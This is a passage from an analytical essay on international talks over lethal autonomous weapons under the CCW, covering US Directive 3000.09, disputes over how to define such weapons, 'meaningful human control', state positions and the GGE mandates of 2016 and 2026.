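The main technical difficulty was predictability, because reviewers have to know what a weapon will do before they can judge whether it will do so lawfully. A weapon may become less predictable as it gains more freedom to determine its own operations, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) asked how anyone could then test it adequately or verify its performance. The United States and Israel accepted part of this, saying in 2016 that a review should establish that a weapon was reliable and predictable.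 A strict reviewer could therefore reject any weapon that testers could not predict, but New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to tell whether a breach of the law had occurred.

China's objection was political. It saw value in reviews but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with deficiencies, and asked whether states had reviewed biological and cyber weapons before using them. India observed that not all states conducted reviews, and asked those that did how many times they had rejected a weapon during study, at deployment or afterwards. Wareham records no figure in reply. About ten of the 94 states present described their reviews or said they conducted them. Others may have conducted reviews without mentioning them, but the number is small for a system that was supposed to make a treaty unnecessary.

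Reviews also have a narrower purpose than the ban's supporters had in mind. A review determines whether one state may lawfully use one weapon, not whether rivals will copy it or start an arms race. India had already urged the 2014 meeting to look at proliferation more broadly.

### Directive 3000.09

The best evidence that a state could restrain itself was a policy the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the policy the first that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

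The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. If they cannot complete an attack within the time the commander intended, they must break it off or request further human input. Operators must have readily understandable controls and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

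The directive then divides weapons by how much scrutiny they need. Three groups go through the normal approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by electronic jamming.

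Anything else needs the approval of two under secretaries of defence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. They must check the design, the test plans and the safeguards against loss of control. Both stages also require a legal review. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all these requirements except the legal review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations.

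A robot that hunts enemy soldiers would fall outside the three groups, so it would need the extra approvals. This explains why Heyns could regard the directive as a form of moratorium. The New York Times reported that he cited it when he said that some states developing such weapons had committed not to deploy them for the foreseeable future. Mark Gubrud had read the directive the opposite way. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), posted on ICRAC's website a few days after the Pentagon released the policy, he called it a "stony rejection" of a ban and said it presumes that the United States will develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons.

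American diplomats accepted neither reading. The directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS, Meier said in April 2016, repeating a phrase from his *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015). He explained that it left open whether the United States should have such weapons and only added requirements to the usual process for acquiring them. That description was accurate, since the text neither bans any weapon outright nor requires any to be developed. It also suited a government that thought it premature to decide where the talks should lead. Heyns was right that, by default, lethal weapons that select people could not go ahead without special approval, but the United States had not promised to withhold that approval.

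The Department of Defense replaced the text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the wording about human judgment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described that version as the latest update in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The order was part of a policy of adopting military AI faster, and he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking what protections there would be if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new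 version by early December.

The directive was a serious set of controls, more detailed than anything the CCW had produced by 2016. But a president can order changes to it without consulting any other state, and other states cannot enforce it.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the fullest humanitarian case against a ban on the first day of the 2014 meeting, in a debate with another roboticist. He called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". Robots could be faster and smarter, he said, and if properly developed they might behave more ethically than soldiers can. He wanted research into this to continue, but said that nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with humanitarian law. Instead of a ban, he backed a moratorium until states had agreed on what they were regulating and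 had found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired ICRAC, replied that decades of research had produced no reliable method for a fully autonomous weapon to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. He added that there was no metric for proportionality, which he believed required an experienced commander. He called Arkin's hopes a "dream". Arkin had imagined one country using the weapons in limited circumstances, but Sharkey expected them to spread widely and encounter other machines, with unknown consequences.

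Sharkey and Arkin disagreed less about the technology of 2014 than this suggests. Sharkey described what machines could do then and in the foreseeable future, while Arkin described what they might do after further research. Neither wanted armies to deploy a weapon that could not comply with the law. They differed on whether the possible benefit justified keeping the option open. Sharkey's point about proliferation matters most here, because even if the robot Arkin described were possible, other countries might build ones that did not comply with the law.

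The U.S. delegation argued from the historical record that weapons had become more precise and in many ways less likely to cause collateral damage, and that LAWS "may continue this trend". In response to the fear that robots would make force easier to use, it said that governments might save lives or prevent gross abuses of human rights if they hesitated less to send peacekeepers. In 2014 the United States had suggested that a weapon might deactivate itself at the last moment if circumstances changed, even when its operators had lost contact with it.

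Precision is only part of the problem, since a very accurate weapon can still hit the wrong person. The ICRC also asked whether armed forces could accomplish the same tasks by remote operation, which might make autonomy unnecessary. This weakens many comparisons between robots and frightened soldiers, because the operator of a remotely controlled robot is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Autonomy would save additional lives only where remote control is too slow, the communication link fails, or the machine's decisions are better than the operator's.

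### A ban on something undefined

Israel told the 2014 meeting that nobody could easily foresee developments 10 to 30 years ahead, and that it was "unfounded" to argue that autonomous weapons could "never" reach certain capabilities. It wanted states to assess each system case by case. It argued that commanders could limit a weapon to a specific territory, target or task, and that programmers could make it wait for human input when the situation was unclear. It also argued that such weapons might comply with the law better than people because they would be more predictable and unemotional. In 2016 Israel expressly rejected a pre-emptive ban and proposed a "step-by-step approach".

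Israel and the ICRC were describing different weapons when they made their seemingly contradictory claims about predictability. A weapon confined to a small area and one kind of target may well be more predictable than a soldier. The ICRC was worried about what happens as these limits disappear. Case-by-case assessment could keep the limits in place, but each state would decide for itself how tight they should be.

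Britain complained in 2016, with some justification, that states could not define what they were being asked to ban. Meier noted that some delegations equated LAWS with machines that could teach themselves, while others used the term so broadly that it included existing computer-enabled weapons. He did not count the Patriot and Aegis air defences as LAWS, and the United Kingdom likewise wanted to exclude existing highly automated weapons. A treaty drafted at that point might have banned equipment on which many navies relied, or banned only weapons that nobody planned to build. France, Italy and Switzerland also called a ban premature.

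Yet the United States had already defined autonomous weapons well enough to regulate its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 contains definitions, although there is no agreed international definition. A definition that works inside one ministry might not satisfy rival states, but it would have given negotiators a starting point. Egypt saw a "contradiction" in having national policies on weapons that supposedly did not exist.

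Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) identified a problem with the British position before the talks began. The government had promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", but it considered a ban unnecessary. If it meant to keep the promise, a ban on weapons without human control would not have stopped it from doing anything it planned to do. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note suggested that attacks could be legal without a human assessing the target or authorising the strike, if engineers solved certain technical problems. The two statements are compatible only if a human who orders a weapon's deployment and then leaves it to choose its own targets still counts as controlling it.

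## Where states parted, and what the meetings decided

At the third meeting of experts, in April 2016, ten states (a record number, according to Wareham) defined in detail what they meant by a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). Their definitions differed so much that a weapon already in service could meet one and fall far short of another.

### Which weapons count

Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys air-defence radars, is a good test case. The crew launch it towards an area where they expect radars to be operating. It circles there until it detects a signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the transmitter. The crew choose the area and the types of signal, but not the individual radar or the moment of attack.

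| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Harpy included? |
|---|---|---|
| "Select and engage", used by Heyns and the Pentagon | Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| Critical functions, proposed by the ICRC | It selects and attacks targets by itself, however simple it is otherwise | Yes |
| France | It moves without human help, selects and attacks targets, and adapts to unpredictable surroundings | No, because it follows fixed criteria |
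| United Kingdom | It understands what a commander intends and why, and acts on that understanding | No, because it only matches signals |
| Switzerland | It wholly or partly replaces a person in tasks that humanitarian law governs | Yes, because it picks the object to strike |

If the crew selected the target by choosing "enemy radars in this area", then humans would also be selecting the targets when they sent a robot into a town to attack "enemy fighters". The "select and engage" test would then not cover most of what worried Heyns.

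Heyns and the ICRC looked only at what happens in an attack. Chris Jenks, an invited expert who also wanted states to focus on the critical functions, called attempts to quantify levels of autonomy "unhelpful". He asked what was worrying about a weapon that could, for example, navigate or refuel by itself. France and the United Kingdom focused more on how sophisticated the machine was. Both expected an autonomous weapon to be somewhat unpredictable, so they were describing a weapon that was more alarming than a Harpy but that nobody had built.

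The Swiss definition was the broadest. It could be this broad because Switzerland did not propose to ban everything it covered, and thought it premature to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Switzerland also asked whether states needed the word "lethal", since armed forces can use autonomous weapons against property too. Japan described LAWS as using force against a human target, which would exclude the Harpy, however autonomous, because the Harpy's target is equipment, but Pakistan counted attacks on objects.

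These differences explain how sixteen states, including France, the United Kingdom and Israel itself, could affirm in 2016 that LAWS did not exist. By the French or British definition they were right. Switzerland was also one of the sixteen, although the Harpy fits its working definition, so it presumably meant something narrower. India declined to offer a definition and called those of other states "self-serving" attempts to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. Its suspicion was reasonable, because a state that defines LAWS very narrowly can support limits on them without giving up any weapon it owns.

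Since then, states have moved back towards the simpler test. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) transcript. According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. A Harpy crew decides neither, so the agreed description seems to fit the Harpy, which Israel already had when it said that LAWS did not exist.

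The weapons have changed as well. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The UN and the Red Cross called autonomous weapons "not part of a distant future" in a joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones but not yet widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. None of these reports names a particular weapon, so it is hard to tell how much of the change since 2016 is in the weapons themselves and how much is in how they are defined.

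### How much human control

Some delegates focused on what people must do rather than on what a machine can do. The phrase they used most, "meaningful human control", came from the British organisation Article 36, which was promoting it by 2013. Wareham reports that by the end of the May 2014 meeting, the need for such control over targeting and attack had become the main common ground for many states. She counts 18 of 32 states as interested in the concept in the opening debate of April 2015. Her footnote names 19, but one of them, Greece, is not on her list of speakers, so 18 is probably right.

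States could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. France called it "too vague" in 2015. Russia affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" over weapons that year, then asked in 2016 what the phrase meant. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, thought the term offered an approach but no answer to the technical, legal and moral requirements.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to supply the content in April 2016. He proposed defining LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control, and listed four key elements of such control:

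- predictable and reliable technology;
- accurate information about the objective and the context in which people use the weapon;
- timely human judgment and action over the weapon's functions;
- a framework for accountability.

Under this approach, the Harpy's status depends on how a commander uses it. If the crew send one briefly against a known radar site in an empty desert, they know what it is likely to hit and can judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful, so they might satisfy all four elements. If they leave it over a city for hours, an enemy may move a radar next to a hospital after the launch. The technology is as predictable as before, but the crew's information is now out of date, and nobody can act on new information unless the crew can call the weapon back.

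Moyes's elements still leave a lot to interpretation, such as how old the information may be. Another speaker, Jai Galliott, argued that humans can keep meaningful control even if they take no part in the decision to use lethal force. If he is right, a rule requiring such control would forbid very little. The Campaign drew the opposite conclusion. Wareham wrote in 2015 that the term "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban", because requiring human control amounts to prohibiting weapons without it. A government that opposed a ban therefore had good reason to be careful about using the phrase.

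The United States said it was willing to discuss the term, but repeated that it preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its 2012 directive. "Appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation. Commanders can also exercise judgment entirely before launch, by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack, so a carefully planned Harpy attack would easily fit the American wording. "Control", by contrast, suggests that someone can still affect the result after launch.

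Michael Biontino, the German ambassador chairing the 2016 meeting, had to find words that both sides could accept. The ICRC had held its own expert meeting a month earlier. Its report, *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), records broad agreement among governments that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but less clarity about what this meant. On the first day of the April meeting, Biontino described a shared view that nobody should delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". He then held three rounds of off-the-record consultations, lasting more than four hours, and states accepted his fourth draft.

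That draft referred to "appropriate human involvement". It kept the American adjective but replaced both "control" and "judgment" with "involvement", a weaker noun because it covers even someone who merely switches a weapon on. Biontino called the wording a "rapprochement", and Wareham called it awkward. In the agreed text, only "views on" appropriate human involvement were of "critical importance", so states committed themselves to discussing the matter but not to any level of involvement.

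The GGE's 2026 report is more concrete. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, and make sure people can stop the weapons where feasible. These measures are closer to Moyes's elements than either slogan is. But the ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on actual prohibitions and had left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

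### The states in between

Many governments wanted neither to ban the weapons nor to rely on existing law alone. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said in 2015 that they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and only the United States and Israel explicitly kept that option open. A government that does not want a weapon now may still hesitate to renounce it permanently while rivals remain free to build it, so a ban is not quite the logical conclusion that Wareham thought it was for a state with no such plans.

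France told the 2016 meeting that it could not consider developing or using LAWS unless they could comply with humanitarian law in a complex environment, but it considered talk of a preventive ban premature. Switzerland agreed that such talk was premature and proposed a "compliance-based approach", which focuses on how people can still meet their duties under humanitarian law when a machine does part of the work. Canada and New Zealand liked the Swiss paper, and Russia called the paper's definition "interesting".

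Germany was among the states interested in meaningful human control. It described its defence ministry's permanent steering group for weapon reviews, and in March 2016 its foreign office co-hosted a workshop in Berlin on definitions. The Netherlands opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but it also opposed a moratorium. It suggested a guide to best practices that could cover such control. These four European states seemed willing to accept more international guidance, but they were not ready to start work on a prohibition.

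China's position was less clear. In 2015 it called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons "worrisome", feared for the strategic balance and said precautions were better than dealing with the aftermath. In 2016 it repeated a proposal to ban "certain evil weapons" pre-emptively. China declined to define LAWS, so nobody could tell which weapons it would have banned, although the proposal sounded like support for the Campaign. Wareham complained that China spent much of the meeting reacting to others without explaining its own policy.

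India asked whether the CCW's purpose here was prevention or regulation, and wanted a balanced definition acceptable to everyone. It was especially worried about wars between comparable opponents, where it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation". Russia was the most openly reluctant to move to more formal talks, which it considered "premature" because states still disagreed about what they were discussing. At the end of the 2016 meeting, it described the agreed recommendations as informal and said they would not prejudge the review conference in December.

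### Why campaigners feared delay

Russia's argument worried supporters of a ban. States could always find another unresolved question, and under the consensus rule a single state could block negotiations. The CCW had disappointed campaigners twice before. In 1996 its first review conference adopted an amended protocol on landmines that they considered weak, so Canada started separate negotiations, the Ottawa Process, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the third review conference failed in 2006 to agree on strong measures against cluster munitions, Norway also started separate negotiations, the Oslo Process, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

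Wareham nevertheless called the CCW a "useful incubator" for both efforts. Years of meetings had given governments time to study the problem and find allies before they left. The Campaign therefore supported further CCW talks, but "not at any cost", and was prepared to look elsewhere. Mexico also said a ban could be negotiated outside the CCW.

The landmine precedent is of limited help. Mines and cluster bombs had already injured large numbers of civilians, so campaigners could show governments the harm they wanted stopped. In 2016, campaigners were asking governments to act against weapons that most states said did not exist. A treaty that the likely builders did not join would also do little about an arms race between them, though it might still make the weapons less respectable.

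### From the chairs' reports to a formal group

The chairs did not choose among the options in their reports. Simon-Michel's 2014 report included a pre-emptive ban among the possible ways forward. Biontino's 2015 report was a 27-page account of that year's deliberations. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties welcomed the three informal meetings but only "took note" of the chairs' reports, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

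The recommendations of April 2016 (CCW/CONF.V/2) carried more weight because states had agreed to them. Both Wareham and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, report that the meeting adopted them by consensus. According to Wareham, they provided that the review conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended GGE, which any interested state could join. The group was to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options".

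The GGE was to identify the characteristics of LAWS and develop a working definition. It was also to consider compliance with humanitarian law, ethical questions, regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation to states and armed groups, and the risks from cyber operations. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, published an analysis of the 2016 meeting that said broad discussions suit learning and narrow ones suit regulation. By that standard, the GGE's agenda was broad enough that it still suited learning.

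In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) welcomed the group but regretted that the recommendations required so little of it. Wareham also called them unambitious. States that disliked the text still let it pass. China was not satisfied but could "live with it", and India accepted a reference to weapon reviews after the chair added "in the context of LAWS".

States left open how long the group should meet. About six weeks over 2017 and 2018 had wide support in April, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) reminded delegates of this at the preparatory committee that autumn. Creating the group had wide support at the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*.

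On 16 December 2016 the review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Under the decision, which the United Nations reproduces in its 2017 report, the group was to meet for ten days in 2017, follow the April recommendations and report to that year's meeting of the parties. The decision made no arrangements for 2018. The parties also kept the term "emerging technologies" and the reference to the convention's "objectives and purposes", wording that delegates had argued over in 2013. The official record supports the Campaign's account of the main steps, including its complaint that states had agreed to further discussion rather than negotiations.

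The change still mattered because a GGE is the CCW's established way of working on a weapon, and its key documents are translated into the UN's official languages, which makes it easier for smaller delegations to take part. Wareham expected the formal status to create pressure for a concrete result. Russia had called formal talks premature in April but did not block them in December.

### The mandate of November 2026

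Ten years later, states were still divided over whether to negotiate a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. That majority was not enough at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference three weeks later. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account published by an advocacy group that favours a treaty, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November the parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, the final document leaves the instrument's nature open and gives the GGE ten days a year until it reports in 2028, when it must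 also recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", ABC News reports. The group now has to draft a text, which is more than states asked of it in 2016, but any one state can still prevent it from recommending a treaty.
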